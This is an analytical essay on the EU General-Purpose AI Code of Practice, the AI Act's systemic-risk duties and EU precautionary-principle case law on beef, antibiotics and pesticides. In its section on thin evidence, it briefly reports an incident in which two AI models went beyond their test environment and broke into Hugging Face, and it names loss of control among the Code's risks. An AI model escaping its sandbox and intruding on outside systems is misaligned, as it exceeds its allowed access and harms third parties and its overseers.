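# Precaution and scarce evidence in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

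## The Code, the AI Act and the risks they cover

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, can do many different tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 to help developers meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Two of the Code's three chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. It commits them to assess and reduce risks for which there are few data and little scientific agreement, such as help with making biological weapons or an AI system that escapes human control. One of that chapter's recitals names the precautionary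 principle, the rule of EU law that lets authorities act against a risk before science has fully established it. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that give reasons and guide interpretation but impose no duties of their own.

### What the Act means by systemic risk

The Code takes its basic terms from the Act, which defines them in the European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the law. Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, but gives no formula for combining them. Multiplying the two would make a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of a million deaths equal to a hundred certain deaths a year, and the definition leaves open whether a company or a regulator should treat those cases alike. Under this definition, any statement about risk needs estimates of both probability and severity, and for the dangers in the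 safety chapter the probability is usually harder to estimate.

Systemic risk, as defined in Article 3(65), is much narrower. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. Because foreseeable effects count, a risk can qualify before anyone has suffered harm. Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer through the firms that build on its model to their customers. In a set of questions and answers, the European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale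 harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The class therefore changes as the technology advances, and a model that matched the best in 2024 may fall well short of them two years later.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators judge with technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). That threshold is a hundred times the 10^23 operations that the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* gives as the mark of a general-purpose model that can generate language.

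Computation is only a stand-in for capability. Better training methods can produce the same capability with fewer operations, so Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the threshold. By May 2026 the Commission was reviewing the threshold.

The first paragraph of *Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of these models (the companies that develop them and put them on the market) four extra duties. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The paragraph does not specify how likely or severe a harm must be before a provider has to withhold a model.

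### Who wrote the Code, and what a signature is worth

Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice to supply this kind of detail. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, ran the drafting. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, including academics, model developers, civil society groups and representatives of the member states, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Independent experts wrote the text. The chairs and vice-chairs for the safety chapter say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier. The title page of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* names nine people. The AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the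 European Parliament Marietje Schaake each chaired a working group. The final text followed three drafts, and providers that sign it, called signatories, commit only to that version.

Providers that sign the Code get a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The Commission also says that it and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose.

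The Code's list of objectives states that "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so a company could follow every measure and still breach Article 55. The Act reserves a stronger effect, a legal presumption of conformity, for harmonised standards written by European standards bodies. Under Article 55(2), as it appears in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, providers may rely on a code only until such a standard exists. A company that does not adhere to the Code has the same duties under Article 55 and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting them.

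In September 2026 the Commission's list of signatories had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A further company, Elon Musk's xAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Not all of the 21 are bound by that chapter in practice, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* makes it optional for firms that neither develop nor intend to develop a model with systemic risk. The list does not show which firms took it on. In July 2025 Meta's chief of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list, which does not show whether a missing firm refused or simply never signed.

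### The position in late 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the new powers: the Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's answers to frequent questions.

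The AI Office has begun to use these powers, sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It is less clear whether the Office has the staff to follow them up. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

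Parliament and Council also amended the Act that summer, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its postponements, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes AI in areas such as employment and in regulated products. In Chapter V, which covers the classification of general-purpose models, their providers' duties and codes of practice, only Article 56(6) changed. The 2024 version allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a formal legal measure. The new version drops that option and has the Commission assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publish the result.

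Recital 41 of the amending regulation explains that codes of practice do not need formal approval because they have "limited legal effect" and carry no presumption of conformity. The amendment thus confirms in law the limited status already stated in the Code's objectives. It does not change the definitions of risk and systemic risk, the compute threshold or the four duties of Article 55(1). A new paragraph elsewhere in the Act entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement, subject to the ordinary budget procedure.

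### From identification to report

A signatory first writes a Framework, its standing document on how it assesses, accepts and reduces systemic risks. It must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. Each model then goes through what Samwald and colleagues call a full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process.

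The company first lists what could go wrong, using what it knows about this model and similar ones, any relevant material from the AI Office, and model-independent information, meaning evidence not tied to one model, such as literature, incident records, market data and forecasts. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. Whatever it finds, it includes four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It then writes scenarios for each systemic risk. A cyber offence scenario might describe a criminal group using the model to break into hospital networks.

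Next, in the analysis step, the company gathers more model-independent information about cyber offence, tests the model, works out how the model's abilities could lead to the harm in the scenario, and estimates the risk. Once the model is in use, the company also uses monitoring to inform the estimate.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It compares its findings with systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk that it set in advance in its Framework and defined at least by model capabilities. It must include a safety margin to allow for error and change. If the risk is not acceptable, the company adds safety mitigations, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, or security mitigations, such as better protection against theft of the model. It then goes back to identification and repeats the sequence.

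The results go to the AI Office in a Model Report, which covers the risks and safeguards of that one model.

The company must complete the whole process at least once before release, and again after certain later changes. Between full rounds, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen, such as after a set period or amount of additional training. It may reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply. The process includes deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and that decision can be no more reliable than the risk estimate it is based on.

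### Why the evidence is thin

Some of these harms have never happened. There is no known case of an AI model enabling a mass-casualty biological attack, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate the probability that Article 3(2) calls for. Years without an attack are also weaker evidence of safety than they may seem. If an event has the same independent chance *p* of occurring each year, the chance of *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Roughly four years have passed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Even if *p* were 53 per cent, four years without an attack would have about a one in twenty chance, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level this record rules out only yearly probabilities above 53 per cent. The calculation also assumes a constant chance, but the models of 2022 could do far less than those of 2026, so the record is even weaker evidence about current models.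 Because the Act defines these risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, older models can have left little record of them.

There is evidence for some of the risks. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The incident is evidence about cyber offence and control over AI agents, but a single case cannot show how often such incidents happen, and this one has no bearing on biological weapons.

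Testing can fill some of the gaps in the record, but test results may not predict how a model performs in use. A test measures performance on a chosen task under chosen conditions, and users can change those conditions by connecting the model to other software, giving it more computing power or trying repeatedly. A model that succeeds at a task once in fifty attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Under recital (b) of the safety chapter, signatories should therefore consider the surrounding software and the computing resources available when the model runs. According to Recital 111 of the Act, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release. Tests can also overstate risk. A high score on written questions about virology does not establish that a novice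 with the model's help could grow a virus in a laboratory. Recital 111 also states that benchmarks "should be strong predictors" of capabilities and systemic risk, but this is an aim rather than a finding about existing benchmarks.

Models change faster than studies of them can be published. Researchers who want to know whether a model helps novices with laboratory work have to recruit participants, run the trial, analyse the results and publish them. By then the provider may have replaced the model, or kept its name and changed its safeguards and the tools it can use. The Code's timetable reflects this pace. Signatories must reassess their Framework at least every twelve months, considering how they expect to develop their models over the following twelve. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. Older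 studies remain somewhat useful because if a model could do something dangerous, a more capable successor probably can too. A finding that the old model was safe is much weaker evidence about its successor, since both the abilities and the safeguards may have changed.

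## The precautionary principle in EU environmental and health law

EU authorities have often had to act on limited evidence, in disputes over beef, animal feed, slimming drugs and pesticides. The precautionary principle, which the Code names in a recital, took its present shape in those disputes. It is based on one article of the EU treaties. The Commission expanded that article into guidelines in 2000, and the EU courts have interpreted it case by case.

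### The Treaty and the Commission's guidelines

Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires EU environmental policy to aim at a high level of protection and to be based on the precautionary principle. The same paragraph lists the principle of preventive action, which lawyers usually apply to dangers that science has established. Precaution applies earlier, when scientists suspect a danger but cannot yet confirm or measure it. Article 191(3) adds that the EU must take account of the available scientific data and of "the potential benefits and costs of action or lack of action". These provisions go back to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. Later treaties renumbered them, so older rulings cite Article 130r or Article 174.

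The Treaty does not define the principle. Under the best-known international version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The declaration does not specify how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

In April 1999 the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, asked for clear guidelines. The European Commission responded with its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which explains how the Commission intends to use the principle and seeks to prevent governments from using it as a cover for protectionism. It also extends the principle beyond the environment to human, animal and plant health. The Communication is presented as general guidance that does not alter the Treaty, but it matters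 more than this suggests because the EU courts check whether an institution has followed its own published guidelines.

### When an authority may use the principle

An authority can invoke the precautionary principle only after someone has identified a potentially harmful effect of a product, process or phenomenon. Scientists must also have evaluated the available data and been unable to determine the risk with enough certainty. If the data allow a reliable estimate, the authority can regulate on that basis without the principle.

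The evaluation has four parts. For an insecticide that might harm bees, scientists would identify the substance and the kind of harm (hazard identification), work out how the harm varies with the dose (hazard characterisation), estimate how much of the substance bees encounter in the field (exposure assessment), and combine these into an estimate of how likely and how severe the damage is (risk characterisation). The Commission wants scientists to attempt all four before anyone decides to act, although any of them may be incomplete. The scientists' report should state how reliable the assessment is and what remains unknown.

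The authority then decides whether to act. It has to consider whether the possible harm would breach its chosen level of protection, and what might follow if it does nothing. According to the Commission, missing proof of cause and effect, the lack of a measured dose-response relationship and the lack of a figure for the probability of harm do not justify inaction. Minority scientific views also deserve attention if the scientists who hold them are credible. The authority does not have to ban anything. It may fund research, inform the public or decide to do nothing, which the Commission also considers a legitimate response.

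### Scientists' caution and political precaution

The Communication separates this political decision from the caution that scientists build into their work. A toxicologist who has only animal data may set the human limit well below the dose that seemed safe in animals, to allow for differences between species and between people. The Commission calls this a prudential approach. It is part of the scientific opinion, and the scientists decide their policy on it before they begin the assessment. The precautionary principle applies afterwards, when decision-makers have the opinion and the uncertainty is still too great.

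Confusing caution in a scientific risk assessment with precaution in the decision based on it can distort that decision. The European Commission notes that scientists may choose the worst-case assumption when data are poor, and that several such assumptions together exaggerate the real risk. If each of the four parts of an assessment overstates the risk threefold and the errors multiply, the final estimate is 3^4, or 81, times the real risk. Accepting this can be reasonable because it gives some assurance that the estimate is not too low. But a minister who does not know that the estimate already includes this caution may mistake it for a scientific finding and add more. The Commission therefore says that risk managers should be fully aware of the allowances in the opinions they receive.

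Scientific prudence also has a limit. A safety factor has to be applied to a number, such as a dose that caused no harm in a study. Where scientists suspect a causal link but have no model from which to extrapolate, they have no number to adjust. According to the Communication, the real dilemma of whether to act arises in these cases.

### Five tests for the measure

If the authority acts, its measure must meet five general principles. These principles apply to all risk management, including action on well-understood risks, and the Commission insists that uncertainty does not justify departing from them.

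Authorities assess proportionality by comparing the measure with the chosen level of protection. A total ban may go too far if tighter controls, lower exposure or a provisional limit would protect people equally well, though sometimes a ban is the only adequate response. Authorities must not aim at zero risk, but they should count harm that emerges slowly. If an effect will surface only in ten or twenty years, they should reduce it when people or ecosystems are exposed, before the harm is visible.

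The test of non-discrimination requires the authority to treat comparable situations alike and different situations differently unless it has objective grounds for doing otherwise. For example, it could not restrict an imported additive and leave an identical domestic one on sale. Under the test of consistency, a measure against a poorly understood substance should be similar in nature and scope to those already taken in equivalent areas where the data are complete. The authority may therefore act earlier because of uncertainty, but it needs some other reason to act more harshly.

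The fourth test requires the authority to compare the short-term and long-term consequences of acting with those of not acting. The comparison should include an economic analysis where appropriate and feasible, and it also covers how effective the options are and whether the public would accept them. Protecting health weighs more than economic considerations. Finally, the authority must review the measure as the science develops. It may keep the measure for as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society, so a provisional measure need not have an end date.

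*The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's official legal website EUR-Lex, lists the same five. The Communication also mentions the option of making the producer supply the missing evidence. Producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives already have to do this, and the Commission would extend the requirement to other products only case by case.

### From British beef to a general principle of law

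Two years before the Communication, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had ruled on a ban on British beef exports. In March 1996 scientific advisers to the British government reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. They thought exposure to BSE, or "mad cow disease", was the most likely explanation. Within days the Commission banned beef exports from the United Kingdom. The British government challenged the ban directly (C-180/96), and farmers challenged it through the English courts (C-157/96).

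On 5 May 1998 the court upheld the ban in both cases. It held that where the existence or extent of a risk to health is uncertain, the institutions may act without waiting "until the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent". It supported this with the environmental article of the Treaty, which lists human health among its aims and applies to farm policy because it requires other EU policies to take environmental protection into account. The central passages, which the Communication reprints, refer to preventive action and do not use the words "precautionary principle". The President of the Court of First Instance (now the General Court), the lower EU court that hears companies' challenges, used the term in an order of June 1999.

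The beef cases allowed the institutions to act as a precaution, but in *Artegodan* (T-74/00 and joined cases), decided in November 2002, the Court of First Instance held that they have a duty to. The case concerned the Commission's order to withdraw several appetite suppressants from the market. The court described precaution as a general principle of EU law that applies wherever the institutions are responsible for public health, safety or the environment. The General Court repeated the definition in its 2018 *Bayer CropScience* judgment. The principle requires authorities to take appropriate measures against "specific potential risks to public health, safety and the environment" and to put those interests before economic ones.

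Under the definition, authorities have this duty only "in the particular context of the exercise of the powers conferred on them", so the principle guides how they use existing powers but does not create new ones. The drug companies in *Artegodan* won because the court found that the Commission had no power to order the withdrawals. The court added that the decisions would have failed anyway, because the experts had changed their criteria for judging whether the drugs worked, while the data had not changed. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2003 on the first ground alone.

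In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (C-236/01), decided on 9 September 2003, the Court of Justice considered Italy's suspension of the sale of foods made from certain genetically modified maize. The foods had entered the EU market lawfully under a simplified procedure. EU law allowed such a suspension if a state had detailed grounds for suspecting a danger. The court interpreted this rule in light of the precautionary principle. It held that a state may act even if it cannot complete a full risk assessment, but that it needs specific evidence. The evidence need not remove the scientific uncertainty, but it must allow the state reasonably to conclude, from the most reliable data and the latest international research, that the measure is necessary to keep potentially dangerous foods off the market.

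Lawyers often cite this formula because it states the permission and the condition together. A commentary on the judgment, *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market*, asks in its subtitle whether both sides won. Arguably they did, since Italy kept the right to act under uncertainty and the companies gained a requirement that Italy produce evidence about these particular foods rather than rely on general unease about genetic modification.

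### Pfizer and the antibiotic in animal feed

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), decided a year before *Monsanto*, treats that evidence requirement in the most detail. For many years farmers had added low doses of antibiotics to feed so that animals would gain weight faster on less food. Virginiamycin was one of these growth promoters, and Pfizer was its only producer. The drug belongs to the streptogramins, a class of antibiotics that doctors also use to treat human infections.

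Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and other streptogramins. The resistance could then pass to people, notably through food, and doctors would lose drugs they needed against dangerous infections. The court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), traces this concern to the 1970s. In 1997 and 1998, the World Health Organization and other bodies recommended ending the practice, either immediately or in stages. Nobody had yet proved that the antibiotics in feed caused resistance in humans.

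Denmark banned virginiamycin first, relying on a report by its national veterinary laboratory. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) recounts that the report conceded there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, but argued that this could change and that continued use of virginiamycin in feed would by then have made resistance more likely. The Commission consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), which replied in July 1998 that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. SCAN said that a full risk assessment would require quantitative evidence of how much resistance passed from livestock.

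A week later Denmark produced a new study on live rats that gave further evidence that resistance could pass from animals to people. SCAN said only that the study added nothing new. On 17 December 1998 the Council nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed, calling the ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research. Four other antibiotics stayed on the market. The Council had an objective reason for treating the banned products differently, because they all belonged to groups that doctors also used to treat people.

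Pfizer asked the court to suspend the ban while the case was pending. The President of the court refused in June 1999, as the Court of First Instance announced in *Economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health* (1999). In the main case, Pfizer argued that the institutions had pursued zero risk and put political expediency before science. The court dismissed the action on 11 September 2002.

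#### Why the Council could depart from the advice

SCAN's role was to give the institutions the facts and a reasoned analysis so that they could make an informed decision. Its opinion did not bind them, but the court held that if they reject an opinion, they must explain why, with reasoning at least as scientifically rigorous as the committee's. In this case the Council had drawn on parts of SCAN's analysis but reached a different conclusion about what to do.

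The Council's use of the rat study was harder to defend. The court found that SCAN's brief dismissal of the study did not count as a scientific opinion, because SCAN had not followed its own procedure and had given no reasons. A committee of national officials had also discussed the study, but the committee was not independent and did not publish its analysis. An authority may do without a proper opinion from the EU's scientific committee only in exceptional circumstances. The court accepted that the circumstances were exceptional because the earlier opinion, the Danish material and Pfizer's own comments had given the institutions enough information to take the study into account.

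#### Why a purely hypothetical risk is not enough

The court held that the Council could act against virginiamycin without proving that it was dangerous or waiting for patients to fall ill with untreatable infections. Requiring conclusive evidence would make the precautionary principle useless, because the principle exists for cases in which there is none. But a preventive measure may not rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", which the court described as mere conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified.

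The reason is that science cannot prove the absence of all risk. No experiment could show that an antibiotic in feed will never do harm. If a bare possibility of harm were enough, an authority could ban any additive regardless of the evidence. The court thought a ban on that basis especially unsuitable for feed additives, because the law already required authorisation before sale as one way of applying the precautionary principle.

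The precautionary principle applies to risks that are more than conjecture but not yet proven. A risk qualifies if it is "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time", as the General Court put it in *Bayer CropScience*. The risk from the additive virginiamycin met this condition. Scientists had described how the harm would come about, three studies supported the link between the additive and resistance in humans, and several expert bodies had reached similar conclusions. The evidence mainly lacked a measurement of how often resistance passed from animals to people.

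The word "adequately" sets no numerical threshold, and it concerns the support for a claim more than the probability claimed. A one-in-a-million chance of grave harm can meet the test if good data support the figure and the authority finds that chance unacceptable. A claim of a fifty-fifty chance does not meet it if no data are offered.

#### Why the authority sets the acceptable level of risk

Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, someone would have had to decide how much risk to an important group of medicines was tolerable in return for cheaper meat. The court left this decision to the political institutions. They set what it called the critical threshold, the combination of probability and severity above which society should not have to bear the risk. They may consider how widespread and lasting the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether it would be delayed. They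 must provide a high level of protection, but it need not be the highest technically possible.

The judges justified this division of work on democratic grounds. SCAN's members had scientific legitimacy but no political responsibility, and "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". The European Parliament could hold the Commission to account but had no such control over SCAN.

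Pfizer's remaining arguments mostly failed at this point, because they disputed how much the harm mattered. The company pointed out that Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully. The court answered that resistance had appeared worldwide, that the institutions had to assess the risk for the whole EU, and that resistance is practically irreversible once it has spread. Pfizer said new antibiotics could replace the streptogramins, and the court replied that doctors need several drugs to choose from. Pfizer also said the resistant bacteria endangered only patients with weak immune systems. The court considered protecting such patients a perfectly valid aim.

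In the companion case, *Alpharma* (T-70/99), the institutions had not even asked SCAN about bacitracin zinc before they banned it. The court upheld that ban too. It accepted that the institutions could rely on research into related antibiotics and on reports from national and international bodies, and that they could exclude from feed, as a group, products also used in human medicine.

### BASF Agro and the duty to look at the consequences

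An authority with some evidence and a serious harm in view can still lose, as *BASF Agro* (T-584/13) shows. The case arose from the Commission's decision in 2013 to restrict four insecticides because of the danger to bees. Three were neonicotinoids (clothianidin, thiamethoxam and imidacloprid) produced by Bayer and Syngenta, and the fourth was fipronil, produced by BASF. Before the decision, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had assessed the risks, and new studies had linked low doses of neonicotinoids to foraging bees failing to return to the hive and to poorer development of bumblebee colonies.

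The General Court decided the challenges on the same day in May 2018. It upheld all the restrictions on the neonicotinoids but annulled the limits on the use of fipronil and the order to member states to amend or withdraw their fipronil authorisations. According to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), the Commission "breached the precautionary principle" in the fipronil case because it had not assessed the consequences of acting against those of not acting for the various interests at stake.

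The part of the measure that banned the sale and use of seeds treated with fipronil remained in force. BASF did not sell such seeds, so the ban did not affect the company directly and BASF had no right to challenge it.

The Commission lost because it had left out the fourth of its own five tests, not because the court found that fipronil was safe for bees or that EFSA's evidence was too weak. Since the precautionary principle now includes steps that an authority must take before it acts, a company can use the principle against an authority that wants to be cautious. The fourth test is not necessarily demanding, because the Communication does not require a full economic analysis in every case and gives health more weight than money. Bayer and Syngenta had also complained unsuccessfully about a missing impact assessment.

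### Is the case law too permissive or too demanding?

Companies say that the courts are too lenient with the institutions, and *Pfizer* gives them good evidence. The EU's own experts found the evidence of risk insufficient, but the Council overruled them, and the court excused the lack of a proper opinion on the most recent study. The court also excused a missing opinion in *Alpharma* on the same day, which makes such exceptions seem less rare than the judges' wording suggests. The standard of review also favours the institutions. In complex scientific matters, the court asks only whether they made a manifest error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion, and does not decide which scientists were right.

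Segnana defends the court. He distinguishes a formal side of precaution, where the judges require independent, transparent and excellent scientific advice, from a substantive side, where they leave the institutions wide discretion. He thinks the judges are right to allow this discretion, because scientists have no special authority to decide which risks a society should accept. He concedes that the court was lenient about the missing consultation, but argues that the duty to give scientific reasons still guards against arbitrary bans.

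The outcomes fit his description fairly well. The institutions won the arguments about scientific evidence in the beef, antibiotic and neonicotinoid cases. They lost *Artegodan* mainly because the Commission lacked the power to act, and *BASF Agro* because it had skipped a procedural step. The courts review an authority's procedure much more strictly than its conclusions. Winning on procedure therefore gives companies limited protection, because the authority can often carry out the missing step and adopt the same measure again.

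Environmental groups and some scholars object for the opposite reason. Judges who defer to an authority when it restricts a product will tend to defer when it approves one too, and anyone who thinks the approval reckless then has to show a manifest error. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* examines challenges to measures that the applicants considered too weak and finds that the court has followed a "quantitative threshold" approach. The article accepts this approach as legally tenable and appropriate, but argues that it cannot capture the true nature of precaution, which the article links to the wider question of what risks a society finds acceptable.

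Such a challenge succeeded in 2007, when Sweden persuaded the Court of First Instance to annul the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat (T-229/04). The judges held that solid evidence which reasonably raises doubts about a substance's safety is in principle enough to refuse approval, even if it does not settle the scientific question. If the authority instead approves the substance with restrictions, it must establish "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the restrictions make its use safe enough. This is much stricter than the review in *Pfizer*, largely because the legislation required the producer to show that the conditions for approval were met.

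Challenges to the legislation itself are harder to win. In *Blaise* (C-616/17), the subject of *Fact or Fiction*, a French criminal court asked whether the EU's pesticide regulation satisfied the precautionary principle. The Court of Justice replied in 2019 that it had found nothing to cast doubt on the regulation's validity. So the principle also binds the legislature, but the judges give lawmakers wide discretion in how to comply with it.

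The next chance to adjust the test may come from litigation over glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, which the Commission reapproved for ten years in 2023. French campaigners asked the General Court to annul the renewal. The court heard the case in April 2026, but the campaigners were still waiting for a decision on 30 October, according to Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026). The German foundation Aurelia brought a separate action over glyphosate on 16 September 2026, accusing the Commission of a failure to act (Gabot's *Glyphosat* (2026)). Another German group has challenged the Commission's practice of extending approvals for years without a new review, using the weedkiller S-metolachlor as its example (Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *DUH-Klage gegen Pestizid-Genehmigungen vor EU-Gericht*).

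Legislation may change the practice sooner than the courts do. In September 2026 the member states backed a package of food-safety amendments that would lengthen approval periods for pesticides, widen the exceptions and give users more time to phase out products that lose approval. PAN Europe's *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026) condemns the package as a rollback of protection. The foodwatch *Legal Opinion Food and Feed Safety Omnibus* (2026) criticises the Commission for proposing it without an impact assessment. BASF won its case on a similar complaint, but here campaigners are using it to oppose a loosening of the rules.

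## What the Code's precautionary recital says and how much it binds

The precautionary principle appears in recital (g) of the safety chapter in the final text of the Code, by Samwald and colleagues. In the first of the recital's two sentences, signatories recognise that the principle has an important role, particularly where "the lack or quality of scientific data" means that nobody can yet assess a systemic risk completely. In the second, they recognise that companies identifying systemic risks should extrapolate from current trends in how fast people are adopting models and where research and development is heading. For example, a company might find that few electricity grid operators use its model today but that the number doubles every year. It would then consider the danger of a widespread failure without waiting until most grids depend on the model.

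Both trends matter under the Act's definition of systemic risk. Adoption rates help predict a model's reach, and research trends help predict which capabilities the most advanced models will have. A company that looked only at today's figures could conclude that a risk was too small to count as systemic and so have no reason to analyse it further.

The recital's first sentence is close to the Commission's Communication of 2000. *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (Vargas and De Gregorio, 2026) quotes the Communication's passage allowing precaution where evidence is "insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain". The recital covers much the same gaps in evidence, but the word "particularly" leaves precaution some role even for well-documented risks. Under the Communication, an authority that can estimate a risk reliably does not need the principle.

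### No restriction, burden of proof or review

In EU health law, the precautionary principle usually leads authorities to act, as with the bans on British beef and on virginiamycin in animal feed. Gulotta (2026), in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, expects the same for AI. She starts from almost the same premise as recital (g), that scientific data do not permit a complete evaluation of a risk, and concludes that authorities could use the principle to stop the deployment of deepfake technology on platforms that children use, because nobody yet knows how it affects them psychologically.

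Recital (g) does not mention restricting, delaying or withholding a model. It does not assign the burden of proof to anyone, although Vargas and De Gregorio count a shift in that burden among the features of precaution in actual policies. It also omits two of the Communication's requirements, to review measures as the science develops and to compare acting with not acting.

Other parts of the chapter fill some of these gaps. Signatories reassess their Frameworks at least once a year and must decide whether each risk is acceptable, and recital (a) comes closer to a rule about proof. But the Code does not present any of these provisions as a consequence of precaution. A lawyer could not argue from recital (g) alone that a company must hold back a model.

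The recital also applies precaution earlier than the Communication, which reserves the principle mainly for the decision that follows a scientific evaluation. The recital applies it to the first step of the assessment, when a company is still looking for possible harms. Caution makes sense at that step because no later step will examine a serious risk that the company leaves out, whereas listing a negligible risk only wastes some work on scenarios and tests.

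Caution in identifying risks does not help with the case the Commission wrote its guidelines for. Suppose a company's forecasts lead it to list a new kind of automated fraud, and its tests are then inconclusive. The company still has to decide whether to release the model, and the second sentence of recital (g) gives it no guidance. Extrapolation is also not cautious in itself. If adoption is slow or progress has stalled, it gives a company a reason to leave a risk off its list. Under the recital, companies should consider trends but need not assume the worst about them.

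The Code also changes who applies the principle. The EU courts developed it as a rule for public authorities, in cases where companies such as Pfizer and BASF were the parties being restricted. Under the Code, a company applies precaution to its own product. Vargas and De Gregorio see this as typical of EU digital law. In food and medicines, they write, companies produce the data, but public agencies keep decisive authority by approving products before sale. In digital regulation, companies largely define their own risk assessments, and regulators depend on what the companies disclose.

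The AI Office may find it hard to check a company's extrapolations. In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety and security chapter warned that the Office seemed to lack the capacity to follow trends at the frontier of AI. They wrote that it was "nobody's job" to scan these developments and work out what they meant for the Office, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit. Their statement is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

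### Proportionality and innovation

Recital (c) sets out the principle of proportionality. The degree of scrutiny, especially the detail in documents and reports, should be proportionate to the systemic risks, and companies need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. The recital cites Article 56(2)(d) of the Act, so proportionality has a basis in the legislation, whereas recital (g) cites no legal provision.

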